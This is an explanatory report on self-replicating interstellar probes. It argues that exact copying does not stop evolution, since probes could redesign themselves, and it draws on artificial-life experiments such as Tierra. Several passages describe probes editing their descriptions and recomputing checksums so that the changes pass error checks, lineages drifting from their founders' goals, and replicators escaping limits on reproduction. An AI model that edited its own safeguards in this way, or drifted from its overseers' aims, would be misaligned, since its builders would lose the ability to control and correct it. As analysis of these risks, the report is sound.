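# Inherited design changes in self-replicating probes that copy themselves without error

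## Self-replicating probes and the argument that exact copying prevents evolution

A self-replicating probe is a spacecraft that can build working copies of itself from material it finds. It would travel to another star, mine the asteroids there, and build offspring that would do the same at further stars. Nobody has built one. The theory dates from the late 1940s, when the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how a machine could reproduce itself. Self-replicating probes now often come up in the debate over why humanity sees no sign of other civilisations.

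Every self-replicating probe carries a description, the stored instructions that it uses to build its offspring and copies into them. Many writers hold that if probes copy the description exactly, bit for bit, their descendants cannot evolve. That argument addresses accidental changes. A capable probe might also change its design on purpose, for example because the system it has reached is short of some metal, and build its offspring to the new design. This report calls such a change a redesign. It is much less clear that exact copying prevents evolution when probes redesign themselves.

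Von Neumann's theory was applied to starships about three decades later. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) traces the idea to informal speculation in 1978 and 1979, followed by Robert Freitas's engineering study of 1979–1980. In that design, as the space engineer Alex Ellery describes it in *Self-replicating probes are imminent* (2022), a fusion-powered starship would deliver a 450-tonne robotic factory, which would grow to full capacity after landing. The physicist Frank Tipler then used the probe in an argument about extraterrestrials. In a passage quoted in Universe Today's *Why Would an Alien Civilization Send Out Von Neumann Probes?*, he wrote that this requires a machine "capable of making any device", including itself, from materials and a program. A civilisation would then pay for only the first few probes.

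Tipler thought self-replicating probes could fill the galaxy in about 300 million years. Ellery estimates nearer one million years for probes travelling at a tenth of the speed of light. He calculates that if every probe makes two offspring per generation and keeps reproducing alongside them, 24 generations yield 424 billion probes, more than enough for every star. Since no probe has turned up here, Tipler concluded that nobody else exists to send one. His critics proposed reasons why a civilisation able to build such probes would choose not to, and the danger of mutation was one of the main ones.

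### Von Neumann's scheme

A machine that copies itself seems to need endless instructions, because its instructions must describe everything inside it, including themselves. Von Neumann avoided this regress by using the instructions twice, once to follow them and once to copy them without interpreting them.

His machine has three working parts, which Zhang, Yuan and Zhang set out in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (2026). The constructor, A, takes any description and builds whatever it specifies out of loose parts. The copier, B, duplicates any description without interpreting it, as a photocopier will duplicate a page in a language nobody in the office can read. The controller, C, runs the other two in order. Write Φ(X) for the description of a machine X. The parent is then A + B + C together with Φ(A + B + C). The controller has the copier duplicate the description,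 gives one copy to the constructor, which reads it and builds a new A + B + C, and attaches the other copy, unread, to the new machine. The offspring now has all that its parent had, including a description to pass on. (Rocha (2024), in *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, counts three copies, because in his version the copier destroys the original and the parent has to keep one for next time.)

Anything a probe needs beyond the ability to reproduce, such as engines, telescopes or the software that picks the next star, is added as a further part, D, and included in the description. If the D section of the description is altered to specify D′, the parent, still A + B + C + D, builds an offspring A + B + C + D′ and gives it the altered description, Φ(A + B + C + D′). Later generations then inherit D′. Damage to the sections for A, B or C will usually leave an offspring that cannot reproduce.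 In this scheme, a change to the parent's body that never reaches the description is not passed on.

Rocha stresses that von Neumann regarded mere self-copying as trivial, since even crystals do it, and was looking for the minimum machinery that would let a lineage (a machine and all its descendants) grow more complex through inherited changes. Von Neumann even proposed making the ability to undergo heritable mutation part of the definition of non-trivial self-reproduction. Those who rely on exact copying to keep probes safe are therefore trying to prevent evolution in a scheme designed to allow it.

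### What natural selection requires

The most often repeated statement of the conditions for natural selection comes from the geneticist Richard Lewontin's 1970 article on the units of selection. Individuals differ in their traits, those with different traits survive and reproduce at different rates, and fitness (roughly the number of offspring an individual leaves) is heritable, so parents and offspring resemble each other in it. In John Maynard Smith's version, entities must multiply, like must produce like, and heredity must be inexact enough that some variation appears. Selection follows when some of the heritable variation affects survival or multiplication.

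Freitas and Merkle apply the second set of criteria to machines. Without variability, they write, replicators are only "units of selection", and evolution by natural selection cannot occur. Differences that already exist can still have consequences under exact copying. Suppose the founders launch equal numbers of two designs, one producing two offspring per generation and the other three. With flawless copying and no redesign, the faster design outnumbers the slower by about 58 to 1 after ten generations. This change in the proportions of existing types is called sorting. Cumulative adaptation, the building up of complex features over many rounds of variation and selection, cannot happen because nothing supplies new types for later rounds.

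Freitas and Merkle describe variability as "inexact heredity", which suggests copying errors. But Lewontin's conditions do not specify where the differences between individuals come from, so either a cosmic ray or an engineer could introduce them.

### The argument from exact copying

Critics raised the worry about mutant probes in print soon after Tipler made his argument. In *Extraterrestrial intelligence*, a set of letters replying to him in Physics Today in March 1982, the physicist and novelist Gregory Benford wrote that the machines "will mutate, just as life does", because no template guarantees perfect reproduction and cosmic rays would steadily alter them. He wrote that they might change their motivations or compete with the home world for raw materials, and that one might return deranged and destroy its makers' biosphere. Three other correspondents, Henriette, John and Miroslav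 Nadj, expected that some machines would eventually cannibalise the rest for ready-made parts. They thought that preventing this permanently would require infallible copying, which would take infinite energy.

In 1983, Carl Sagan and William Newman made the best-known argument that mutation could make self-replicating probes dangerous. As Wiley (2011) recounts in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, they argued that a mutation might allow and motivate probes to wipe out their builders' home world, or to break any limit on their rate of reproduction until they had turned all the matter in the galaxy into more probes. They concluded that a prudent civilisation would never build them.

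Tipler had conceded the danger in the 1980 paper that Sagan and Newman were attacking. According to Wiley, he replied that engineers, unlike evolution, have foresight and can build in restrictions that make any mutated offspring stillborn. Wiley suggests that a checksum might be enough. This is a short number computed from a block of data, and it almost certainly changes if the data change, so a mismatch reveals the damage. He also compares the risk with that of cancer. Filling the galaxy takes about 100 billion replications, while a human body goes through some 10,000 trillion cell divisions in a lifetime, 100,000 times as many, and many people never develop a malignancy. From this he puts the risk for the whole galaxy at about a hundred-thousandth of one person's. The estimate is loose because it assumes a probe is as likely to go wrong per copy as a cell is. It also leaves out that a cancer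 ends with the body it kills, while a runaway lineage of probes would have no such limit.

Later writers focused on preventing mutants rather than catching them. Freitas and Merkle, writing about molecular manufacturing on Earth, considered any capacity to evolve a hazard. They recommended a "digital asexual reproductive system" that produces the same design generation after generation, with designs so brittle that a small random change would almost always stop the machine working. Carl Shulman applied the idea to interstellar colonisation in 2012 on his blog, Reflective Disequilibrium. Computers can compare redundant copies and use error-correcting codes, which makes substantive mutation many orders of magnitude rarer than in life on Earth. Ellery proposed using the same methods to halt evolution in probes, and his *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025)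 restates the case, with several layers of coding and a cap on the number of generations.

Put together, the reasoning runs as follows.

1. Natural selection can go on changing a population only if new heritable differences keep appearing in it, and those differences affect reproduction.
2. Probes inherit through the description, so a heritable difference between probes is a difference between descriptions.
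3. Descriptions come to differ because copying goes wrong.
4. Error correction, backed by checks that stop a damaged probe from reproducing, keeps copying from going wrong.
5. Probes therefore do not come to differ, and do not evolve.

If copying errors are the only source of differences, exact copying does prevent evolution. That assumption is a fair approximation for most of biology, since organisms do not edit their genomes before reproducing. Intelligent probes, however, could edit their own designs before copying themselves. People who propose interstellar probes generally want them to be intelligent, and Wiley imagines minds well beyond the human level.

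### What error correction guarantees

Error correction adds redundancy to stored or transmitted data so that the receiver can find and undo accidental changes. Ellery's example is the Golay code, which turns 12 bits of data into a block of 23. The 4,096 possible 12-bit messages give 4,096 valid blocks. Flipping up to three bits of a valid block can produce 2,048 different results, including the unchanged block. Multiplying 4,096 by 2,048 gives exactly 2²³, the number of possible 23-bit blocks, and each of these is within three flips of exactly one valid block. The receiver restores that valid block, which corrects up to three errors. If there are four errors, the receiver restores the wrong block without detecting the mistake.

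The protection is therefore probabilistic, but the chance of an error can be made very small. If each bit flips independently one time in a thousand, 12 unprotected bits arrive damaged about 1.2 per cent of the time, and a Golay block decodes wrongly about nine times in a billion. That still leaves about nine bad blocks in a description of a billion blocks, or 1.5 gigabytes. Ellery proposes interleaving codes and nesting them inside one another, which takes more memory. He also cites Claude Shannon's coding theorem, which he says guarantees zero error below a certain rate of transmission. Strictly, the theorem shows that the error rate can be made as close to zero as one likes, which is enough for the argument and answers the Nadjs' objection that error-free copying would take infinite energy.

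If error correction works perfectly, each offspring receives exactly the description its parent sent. In symbols, dₙ₊₁ = sₙ, where dₙ is the description a probe of generation n starts with and sₙ is the one it sends to its offspring. For every generation to have the founders' description d₀, each probe must also send what it received, so that sₙ = dₙ. No code can ensure this, because a code operates on whatever the sender puts into it. For example, a probe might rewrite the section on smelting to suit a system poor in titanium, then encode and transmit the result. Its offspring would receive the rewritten section perfectly, and so would theirs. The redundancy that corrects damage from cosmic rays would also preserve the probe's deliberate changes. If anything, exact copying makes a redesign more securely heritable than a mutation is in any living thing.

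Exact copying of the description also does not rule out inherited faults in the hardware. Freitas and Merkle report a concern raised by Chris Phoenix and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two writers on nanotechnology, that a misshapen robot arm might build arms with the same defect from an unchanged blueprint, much as a misfolded prion protein makes other proteins misfold. Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, proposes that runaway errors of this general kind, arising from the limited accuracy of a probe's components, explain why no probes have reached the solar system. Ellery first answers that protecting the description removes any error catastrophe, but this doesn't solve the problem, since Kowald's errors can accumulate in parts that a perfect description specifies. Ellery's other answer, regular measurement and calibration against precise standards, does address this problem.

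Some of these authors did see that a probe might alter itself deliberately. Freitas and Merkle warn that safety falls as replicators gain the ability to learn from their surroundings and to pass richer memories to their offspring. Ellery observes that a replicator could exceed its programming only if it could inspect and redesign itself, which he would prevent by storing its mind in read-only form. Freitas and Merkle also describe a checksum that acts as an activation key, without which construction halts. Such a key would keep a redesigned offspring from starting if the founders fixed the reference value and no probe could change it, but not if each parent computed a new checksum from the description it was about to send.

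These measures do far more than correct errors, and they are in tension with the probe's purpose. Ellery himself writes that an interstellar probe needs a high degree of autonomy to adapt to different stellar environments, and that such adaptability implies a capacity to learn or evolve. A probe with an entirely read-only mind would probably not meet that requirement unless its founders foresaw every environment it would reach.

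### Three outcomes that exact copying was meant to prevent

Critics and defenders of probes have tended to discuss "mutation" as one danger, but they had at least three in mind. The first is change in design. Freitas and Merkle wanted a replicator that produces the same thing every time, and Ellery wants to stop lineages from diverging. The second is adaptation towards faster reproduction, where descendants become steadily better at multiplying, whatever else they were built to do. Sagan and Newman's probes that escape every limit on their numbers are the extreme case, and the Nadjs' cannibals are a milder one. The third is loss of the founders' goal, as in Benford's machines whose motivations change. Gradual loss over successive redesigns is called goal drift.

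If every probe receives the founders' description intact, follows it exactly and passes it on intact, a lineage cannot change its design, come to reproduce faster or lose its founders' purpose. That is probably why nobody had much reason to distinguish these three changes. If probes can redesign themselves, the changes need not occur together. A lineage that swaps one smelting process for another has changed its design, but it may reproduce no faster than before and still survey planets as its founders intended. A better smelter might let it reproduce faster without changing its purpose. A lineage could also lose its purpose and reproduce more slowly as a result, for instance if a probe rewrote its own priorities and stayed to study a single star. Selection would then work against that lineage.

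## How a deliberate design change is passed to offspring

A probe builds its offspring with the energy and materials available at its new star, and these vary from star to star. Proxima Centauri, the Sun's nearest neighbour, radiates about 0.16 per cent as much energy as the Sun. A solar furnace designed for an orbit like the Earth's would need roughly 600 times the mirror area to do the same work at the same distance from Proxima, or would have to orbit 25 times closer. The proportion of iron in nearby stars ranges from about a third of the Sun's to about twice, and planets and asteroids form from the same cloud as their star. One system may have a broad belt of small bodies that a probe can mine easily, while in another most of the metal may lie deep inside planets.

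A shortage of a single element can stop a probe from replicating. Ellery and Eiben, in *To Evolve or Not to Evolve?*, describe a self-replicating factory for the Moon that needs tungsten, nickel, cobalt and selenium from asteroid debris. Without them it cannot make the magnets in its motors, the steel in its cutting tools or the cathodes in its vacuum tubes. They count this as a safety feature, since whoever controls the supply can halt replication. A probe of fixed design would also stop replicating at a star with little accessible tungsten, even if no one had decided that it should.

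The founders could send scarce materials along, but mass is expensive to launch. Centauri Dreams' *Growing the Interstellar Probe* (2009) points out that the more a probe takes from the destination, the lighter it can be at launch, which raises the question of how flexible its design must be once it arrives. Centauri Dreams' *Future AI* (2019) describes a more ambitious "Philosopher" probe, which would use what it had learned on the approach to choose its exploration strategy on arrival, and could build several sub-probes from local resources.

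Local conditions can also affect how a probe ought to reproduce. Freitas and Gilbreath (1982), in *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, the proceedings of a 1980 NASA summer study, suggest that a large, rich deposit might justify scattering many minimal "seeds" that mature early. Where ore lies in scattered pockets, a machine might do better with fewer, more fully developed offspring that spend longer under their parent's guidance. A probe limited to one strategy would waste time in systems better suited to the other.

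A probe can adapt in all these ways without its offspring inheriting the changes. Freitas and Gilbreath consider a machine that alters its program during its lifetime and then passes on either the program it received from its parent or the altered one. A machine that has rebuilt part of its body might likewise build offspring to the old pattern or the new one. It could also build them to the old pattern but write the change into their instructions, so that they could later rebuild themselves to match their parent. Freitas and Gilbreath write that perfect fidelity between generations is "not necessary or even desirable in all cases".

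### Editing the description

A probe can most directly make a change hereditary by editing its description before using and copying it. Von Neumann's scheme passes on any edit to the description of D, the part with no role in reproduction. An intelligent probe could also edit the sections for the constructor, the copier or the controller, where random damage is usually fatal, because it could test the result first. Freitas and Gilbreath's list of abilities for such machines includes simulating a machine from its description, building it and observing how it behaves.

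Suppose the founders' description specifies cutting tools made of tungsten steel, which in Ellery and Eiben's account is 9 to 18 per cent tungsten. A probe arrives in a system where it can find almost no tungsten. It needs cutting tools to machine the parts of an offspring, so it chooses plain carbon steel instead. This requires only iron and carbon, but it softens at a lower temperature, so the new tools have to cut more slowly.

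The relevant entries might be the percentage of carbon, the percentage of tungsten and the cutting speed in metres per minute. In the founders' version these are 1, 18 and 30. The probe changes them to 1, 0 and 10. Suppose the checksum is simply the sum of the entries. The original checksum is 49, and the edited entries add up to 11. If the probe left the 49 in place, its offspring would find a mismatch and treat the new recipe as damage. So the probe stores 11 as the new checksum and adds fresh redundancy to the edited section.

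A probe that changes its design also has to update its backups. One scheme that Ellery and Eiben discuss stores a message three times and takes a majority vote, so if the probe edited only one copy, the other two would outvote it. An edit survives error correction if the probe makes it in every copy and then recomputes the checksum.

From then on, the safeguards protect the new recipe. If a cosmic ray changes the cutting speed from 10 to 11, the sum becomes 12, and the offspring restores the 10 from its backups. If damage happened to change the tungsten entry from 0 back to the founders' value of 18, the offspring would also treat that as an error and restore the 0.

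As long as no descendant edits it again, the new recipe passes down the lineage as reliably as the old one would have. Real codes leave a small chance of error. Ellery and Eiben say that spacecraft routinely achieve one wrong bit in a billion, and they consider one in 10¹⁵ desirable for replicators. At the lower rate, an edited million-bit section on cutting tools has about a one in 40 million chance of changing at all over 24 generations, the number it would take for Ellery's probes to outnumber the galaxy's stars.

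The edit has created a variant, a line of probes whose design differs from the founders' because of a redesign. If every probe in the line makes two offspring, the tenth generation will contain 1,024 probes with carbon-steel tools. Some of them will be in systems with plenty of tungsten but will cut at a third of the speed they could, because an ancestor overwrote the better recipe. A descendant can recover that recipe only if it knows enough metallurgy to work it out again or if an ancestor kept the old text.

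### Building a different kind of machine

A probe can also keep its own description unchanged and write a second one for a different machine. Freitas and Merkle point out that von Neumann's constructor and copier accept any description, so a machine can build others unlike itself and give them copies of the instructions it used. If such an offspring can also build and copy, its own offspring will be replicas of it and may look nothing like the original probe. The original probe can still make copies of itself.

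A new design is inherited only if the machine built to it can reproduce and receives a description of that design. A telescope or a small survey craft with no factory has no offspring. If the parent built a new type of replicator but loaded it with the parent's own description, that replicator would build machines of the parent's type, and the new design would be lost after one generation.

Freitas and Gilbreath compare this process to infection by a virus. A cell that reads viral DNA will build virus particles until it bursts, because its machinery follows instructions whether or not they benefit the cell. They add that a universal constructor might make many sterile machines, but once it makes one that can copy itself and carries the instructions for doing so, growth can become "explosive". Error correction would not interfere with this process, and would ensure that the new machine received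 its unfamiliar description intact.

### Copying the body

A machine could in principle make its offspring by examining itself instead of reading a stored description. Von Neumann considered this, and in the 1970s Richard Laing designed automata that do it. Freitas and Merkle describe one of his schemes, in which the machine is a string of simple components, including a general-purpose constructor, a special-purpose constructor and a destroyer, which removes components. Slightly simplified, the scheme works as follows.

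1. The special-purpose constructor builds some temporary helpers, including an analyser, an inferrer and a second constructor.
2. The analyser identifies each component of the original string. The inferrer uses this information to direct the second constructor, which builds an emitter, a device that can write out a description of the original.
3. The emitter writes the description, and the destroyers then remove the emitter and the helpers.
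4. The general-purpose constructor follows the description and builds a copy of the whole original string.
5. The destroyer erases the description.

The description exists only while the machine is reproducing, and it records the parent as it is at that moment. Laing observed that the offspring would therefore reproduce "any acquired characteristics" of the parent. A probe that had fitted itself with carbon-steel tools would pass them on without editing anything. It would also pass on a worn bearing or a botched repair, because a scan cannot distinguish an improvement from damage. Freitas and Merkle report Peter Silcox's warning that variation could easily enter a lineage this way. A random fault might disable the subsystem meant to prevent evolution, and all later generations would then lack it.

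Error correction can protect the scan from noise on its way to the constructor, but it cannot compare the scan with an earlier version of the design. A probe with both a scanner and a stored description can make that comparison. Freitas and Gilbreath note that such a machine could copy itself either from its stored "genetic" description or from its present structure, and they call the second option "transmission of acquired characteristics". It could also look for discrepancies between the two and resolve them. A change to the body is lost if the probe rebuilds the body to match the description, and becomes hereditary if the probe rewrites the description to match the body.

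Scanning a whole probe would be hard. Von Neumann objected, as Taylor reports in *On Self-Reproduction and Evolvability*, that an object must stay still while it is being read. A tape does, but a working machine is, in his words, "live and reactive". Copying a solid object is also harder than copying a line of symbols, because the copier must capture how the parts fit together in space. Friedman, another critic quoted by Freitas and Merkle, could not see how sensors would reach the interior of a molecular machine, where most of its structure is. The physical demonstrations are modest. Suthakorn and Chirikjian built a transistor circuit from LEGO-based parts, with no stored instructions for its construction. A robot assembled a replica using commands derived from the circuit's observed layout, but it did not copy itself. Freitas and Gilbreath thought a stored program should probably be the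 central method for any real replicator, and a probe would more plausibly scan a few parts it had altered than its entire body.

Laing's automata are the nearest thing in the research literature to machines that pass on their own redesigns. *More Recent Developments*, a chapter in a history of self-replicating machines, classes them as Lamarckian, meaning that offspring inherit characteristics their parents acquired during life. It also covers a 1991 paper in which Doyne Farmer and Alletta Belin considered artificial organisms that modify their own genetic material. The chapter treats this as going beyond ordinary Lamarckian inheritance, because a species would be changing itself intentionally. A later chapter, *The Next Evolution*, reports no known scientific investigation, or at least no serious one, of a machine that deliberately designs an improved version of itself. Nobody has observed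 such inheritance in a physical lineage, so the case for it in probes rests on the logic of the copying process and on small models.

### Passing on what a probe has learned

A probe controlled by a neural network learns by adjusting the network's weights, the numbers that set how strongly its units influence one another. After a working lifetime, the parent could copy its weights into its offspring. *The Next Evolution* suggests a similar process, in which a parent copies its "brain state" directly into its offspring's brain. The offspring would start with everything the parent had learned about finding ore or repairing a smelter, but also with habits that suited only the parent's star.

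Whether copying the weights to offspring counts as a change to the description depends on where the founders stored them. If the weights are part of the description, copying them edits it, and the parent must recompute the checksum as before. If they are in a separate memory, two probes with identical descriptions will pass every check on the description but may still behave differently and pass that difference to their offspring. The argument from exact copying depends on probes inheriting only through the description. To ensure this, the founders would have to treat everything a parent transmits as part of the description and protect all of it.

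Ellery and Eiben propose error-correcting codes to prevent evolution in their lunar factory. Because these codes do not prevent learning, they also propose fixing the neural network's weights so that the machines cannot learn while they work. They admit that this creates a "quandary", because manufactured analogue circuits vary slightly and each network needs some adjustment of its weights to work properly. A probe that makes its own circuits at every star would face the same difficulty.

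Learned changes are also harder to reverse than a change of alloy. Training alters many weights at once, and the same weights usually serve several abilities, so a probe cannot undo one unwanted habit by restoring a single old value. If it saved an earlier set of weights, it can restore the whole set, but it loses whatever it learned in between. Otherwise it has to retrain.

### Tools that reproduce their own flaws

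Hardware can pass a change to the next generation even if neither the description nor the software records it, as in Phoenix and Yudkowsky's example of a misshapen robot arm. The flaw has to be mild enough that the part still works. Yudkowsky, quoted by Freitas and Merkle, concludes that there would then be heritable information that "bypasses the manufacturing instruction streams".

The lead screw of a lathe shows how this might happen. The screw sets how far the cutting tool travels with each turn, so if its thread is 0.1 per cent too coarse, the threads it cuts will be 0.1 per cent too coarse as well, including those on a new lead screw. In general, let xₙ be the error in generation n, r the fraction that a tool passes to the tools it makes, and e any fresh error. Then

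xₙ₊₁ = r·xₙ + e.

For the lead screw, r is about 1, and the flaw persists indefinitely. If r is 0.5, less than a thousandth of the original flaw remains after ten generations. If r is above 1, the flaw grows until something fails to fit.

Such flaws begin by accident, but a probe could use the same effect on purpose. Freitas and Merkle describe Chirikjian's proposal for a lunar factory that would launch its offspring across the Moon with an electromagnetic railgun. The railgun's parts are far too heavy to send from Earth, so the first factory would bring a few samples, make moulds from them and cast thousands of copies in local metal. A probe that worked this way could reshape a sample before making the mould. Every cast would then have the new shape, and if the probe gave some casts to its offspring as samples, later generations would inherit the change without any edit to a file.

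Error correction cannot detect a change of this kind, but the regular calibration that Ellery recommends can, provided that the measuring instrument does not share the fault. A ruler made on the faulty lathe might be 0.1 per cent too long, which would make the faulty screw appear correct. Calibration works if the reference comes from outside the line of tools that produced the part. The wavelength of light emitted by a particular atom would do, since it is the same at every star. Once the probe has found the fault, it can make a corrected tool from the description, which still holds the right dimensions.

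### Designs that arrive from elsewhere

A probe may also adopt a design that it did not devise. According to *More Recent Developments*, Tipler argued that such a probe could never become obsolete, because its makers could instruct it by radio to build their latest devices after it reached its star. Designs might also come from other probes. Freitas and Gilbreath describe a machine that meets an unfamiliar one, examines its structure, simulates its behaviour and perhaps builds a duplicate to observe. After comparing the other machine with those known to be harmless, it chooses a policy between "friendship" and "enmity". It could then add features of the other machine to its own reproductive cycle, which they liken to symbiosis in biology.

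Sending designs by radio lets a change spread between lineages as well as from parent to offspring, and much faster than probes can travel. Between stars ten light years apart, a radio message takes ten years, while a probe moving at a tenth of the speed of light takes a hundred. Freitas and Merkle compare the exchange of designs to horizontal gene transfer, the movement of DNA between organisms of different species, and consider replicators safer if different kinds cannot exchange designs. The codes that protect a transmission ensure that the design arrives as sent, but they cannot show that it is sound or that the sender meant no harm.

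A probe that adopts a foreign design can later reverse the change if it has kept its old design. But reversing a change, however the probe acquired it, affects only that probe and the offspring it has yet to build. Offspring it has already launched will carry the change to their own stars unless a correction overtakes them and they accept it.

| Route | Is the change heritable? | Would error correction detect it? | Can a probe undo it? |
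|---|---|---|---|
| Editing the description | Yes | No, if the parent updates every copy and the checksum | Yes, if it kept the old text; otherwise it must redesign the part |
| Building a different machine | Yes, if the new machine can reproduce and has its own description | No | The parent can stop building it; the new machine needs a copy of the older description |
| Self-inspection | Yes, along with wear and damage | No; comparison with a stored description would reveal it | Yes, if it has a stored description to rebuild from |
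| Copying learned data or weights | Yes | No | Only by restoring saved weights or retraining |
| Tools that reproduce their flaws | Yes, for as long as each generation of tools passes the flaw on | No, because the description is intact | Yes, by measuring against an independent standard and remaking the tool |
| Adopting a received design | Yes, if the probe adds it to what it passes on | No; the codes confirm only that it arrived as sent | Yes, if it kept its earlier design |

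## Programs that evolve without copying errors

Computers copy data almost perfectly, so self-copying programs can show whether a lineage needs copying errors in order to change. Ray (1995), in *A Computational Approach to Evolutionary Biology*, explains that because of this reliability, an experimenter has to introduce errors, or some other source of variation, before anything evolves. Researchers have run two systems without copying errors, and in both of them programs still produced new code that they could pass on. This is possible because a running program can alter what is in memory even if the computer carries out every copying instruction correctly.

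### Replicators from random code

Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024), in *Computational Life*, started with random programs. They extended Brainfuck, a programming language with eight instructions, so that a program's instructions and data share one strip of memory, called a tape. A running program can therefore overwrite its own code. Four of the extended language's ten instructions move two markers, called heads, left and right along the tape. Two add one to or subtract one from the byte under the first head, two copy a byte from one head's position to the other's, and the last two mark the start and end of a loop. Since a byte has 256 possible values, a random 64-byte program contains two or three instructions on average.

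Each run began with 131,072 programs of 64 random bytes. In each round, or epoch, the computer did the following.

1. It picked programs at random and put them in pairs.
2. It joined the two tapes of each pair into one tape of 128 bytes.
3. It ran the joined tape from the beginning until the program ended or had read 8,192 characters.
4. It cut the tape in half and returned both halves to the population.

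A program spread only if running it left a copy of itself in its partner's half of the tape. The experimenters never copied or rewarded programs. One replicator that arose this way is a short loop. On each pass, one head moves a step right through the program, the other moves a step left through the partner, and the loop copies a byte from the first head's position to the second's. This writes the program backwards, but the copy still works because the program reads the same in both directions.

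Replicators are hard to count directly because one may copy only part of itself or depend on others. The study instead measured how much repeated structure the whole population contained. Its score is the number of bits per byte needed to store the population using only the frequency of each byte value, minus the number needed by a good compression program. For random bytes, both numbers are about eight, so the score is about zero. If the population consists of copies of one program of 64 different bytes, the first number is six and the second is close to zero, so the score is close to six. Runs counted if they reached a score of at least 1, so a replicator that soon died out would be missed.

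They made 1,000 runs under each of several conditions.

| Starting population | Random mutation | Length in epochs | Runs in which replicators took over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random programs | On, at 0.024 per cent | 16,000 | About 40 per cent |
| Random programs | Off | 16,000 | About the same |
| Random programs, with pairings fixed in advance | Off | 16,000 | About 50 per cent |
| Random programs | On | 128 | 3 runs in 1,000 |
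| Random programs and one hand-written replicator | On | 128 | 22 per cent |

Raising the mutation rate generally made replicators appear sooner, but switching mutation off hardly changed how often they appeared. In the runs with fixed pairings, nothing random entered after the start, so the initial bytes and the pairings determined everything that followed. Replicators were unexpectedly more common in these runs.

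Replicators might have been present by chance in the random starting code. The 128-epoch runs were meant to test this, since a replicator present from the start would have had time to spread. The test is imperfect because a replicator can die out early, and the hand-written one took over in only 22 per cent of runs. But if replicators formed by chance did about as well as that one, about 14 starting populations in 1,000 contained one, far fewer than the 400 to 500 in which replicators eventually took over.

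### Where the new code came from

In the runs without mutation, the copy instructions never failed, but running the programs still made them differ. The argument from exact copying does not account for this, because it rests on the assumption that descriptions come to differ through copying errors.

A correct addition can change what a program does. In the standard character code, the plus sign is number 43 and the comma is number 44. Suppose that the computer stores instructions by these numbers, and that a program runs its "add one" instruction, written as a plus sign, while the first head is over another plus sign. That byte becomes a comma, which is one of the two copy instructions. If the program later copies itself, the copy will contain the comma too. Programs also make new combinations by copying correct bytes into new places. In one run, with mutation on, every byte had a unique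 label that moved with it when a program copied it. The first replicator formed around epoch 2,355, as bytes passed from one tape to another.

The runs without mutation are good evidence that replicators can arise and take over without copying errors, but weaker evidence for cumulative adaptation. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also saw replicators improve in successive waves in a version that used the instructions of the Z80, an eight-bit microprocessor. Early replicators copied themselves a couple of bytes at a time, and later ones replaced them by using an instruction that copies a whole block. But that version included random mutation, so it does not show that self-modification alone would have produced the later waves.

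The programs also change code blindly. Each run had 131,072 programs and lasted 16,000 epochs, and in at least half of the runs no replicator took over. A probe that altered its smelter would have a reason for the change and could test it first, so one can't infer from these frequencies how often a careful designer's changes would succeed or do harm.

### A language in which no replicators appeared

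The result depended on the programming language. In a version of Forth, another simple language, a single byte can copy itself into the partner's tape, and replicators took over within 1,000 epochs in almost all of 1,000 runs. Replicators never appeared in SUBLEQ, whose only instruction subtracts one stored number from another and jumps to a new place if the result is zero or less. The shortest SUBLEQ replicator the researchers managed to write took up 60 of the 64 bytes. They then designed a variant that allowed a 25-byte replicator, but none arose from random programs in that variant either, and after billions of executions the population still looked almost entirely random.

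Agüera y Arcas and colleagues suspect that length is a large part of the explanation, since the first replicators in the other languages were much shorter. They do not think it is the only factor, and they have no general theory of which languages will produce replicators.

SUBLEQ gives some support to Freitas and Merkle's advice to make replicators brittle, because blind changes to SUBLEQ code almost never produce anything that can reproduce. But this protection depends on the changes being blind. Researchers who understood the language could write a replicator directly, and when they added one to a random population, its copies often took over quickly. A probe that understands its own design could also write a working replicator directly.

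### Tierra with mutation switched off

Tierra is a simulated computer in which programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Ray (1991), in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, started each run with one hand-written program of 80 instructions, called the ancestor. The ancestor finds its beginning and end, calculates its length, reserves a block of memory of that size, copies itself there one instruction at a time and releases the copy to run independently. When the memory fills up, the system removes programs, mainly the oldest and those that make the most errors, but leaves their code in place. Avida, a later system that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues compare with Tierra, also starts from a hand-written replicator, and it gives extra running time to programs that perform other computations. Because both systems start with a working replicator, they can be used to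 study what happens to replicators but not how replication begins.

Ray normally had Tierra flip about one bit for every 10,000 instructions it ran, and another for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions that programs copied. He also made the instructions slightly unreliable, so that an instruction to add 1 would occasionally add 2 or 0. He writes that without mutations at the start there would be no evolution. The ancestor copies itself exactly, so all its descendants would be identical.

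It stops holding once the population becomes more varied. Mutation soon produces parasites, and Ray traces one of them to a single flipped bit. Programs in Tierra mark places in their code with short patterns, and the flipped bit turns the pattern that marks the copying routine into the one that marks the program's end. The altered program therefore measures itself as 45 instructions long and copies only those, which leaves out the copying routine. Its offspring cannot reproduce alone, so they run a neighbour's copying routine, which Tierra allows.

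Ray reports that once such a community has formed, evolution can continue without flipped bits or unreliable instructions. The parasites are "sloppy replicators" that move pieces of code from one program to another and rearrange whole genomes. He had not worked out the mechanism, but he thought the parasites probably fail to distinguish living code from dead or half-copied code. If so, the computer copies each instruction correctly, but a program sometimes directs it to the wrong ones. A program might, for example, copy 30 instructions of its own and 15 from the remains of a dead neighbour, and its offspring would inherit the mixture.

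The best evidence for this comes from Ray's own experiments. He set the mutation rate to zero to stop evolution, so that he could see how a fixed set of program types would compete. When parasites were present, they scrambled the genomes and the population kept evolving, so Ray also had to require every program to breed true.

The experiments also show sorting among existing types. With mutation stopped, Ray ran a community of self-replicating programs of 20 sizes for 30 million instructions, and only the eight smallest sizes remained. When he repeated the experiment with one type of parasite added, 16 sizes remained, including the parasite. The proportions changed greatly in both cases.

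Ray describes evolution without mutation in only a few sentences and doesn't give the number of runs, the rate of change or a measure of how far the programs improved. With mutation on, one lineage shrank from 80 instructions to 22, and the number of steps it needed to reproduce fell from 839 to 146. He gives no comparable figures for populations that relied on scrambling alone, and their initial variety had also come from mutation. A program's own method of copying can also introduce too many errors for it to survive, as happened to a hand-written replicator in Coreworld, another system that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues review.

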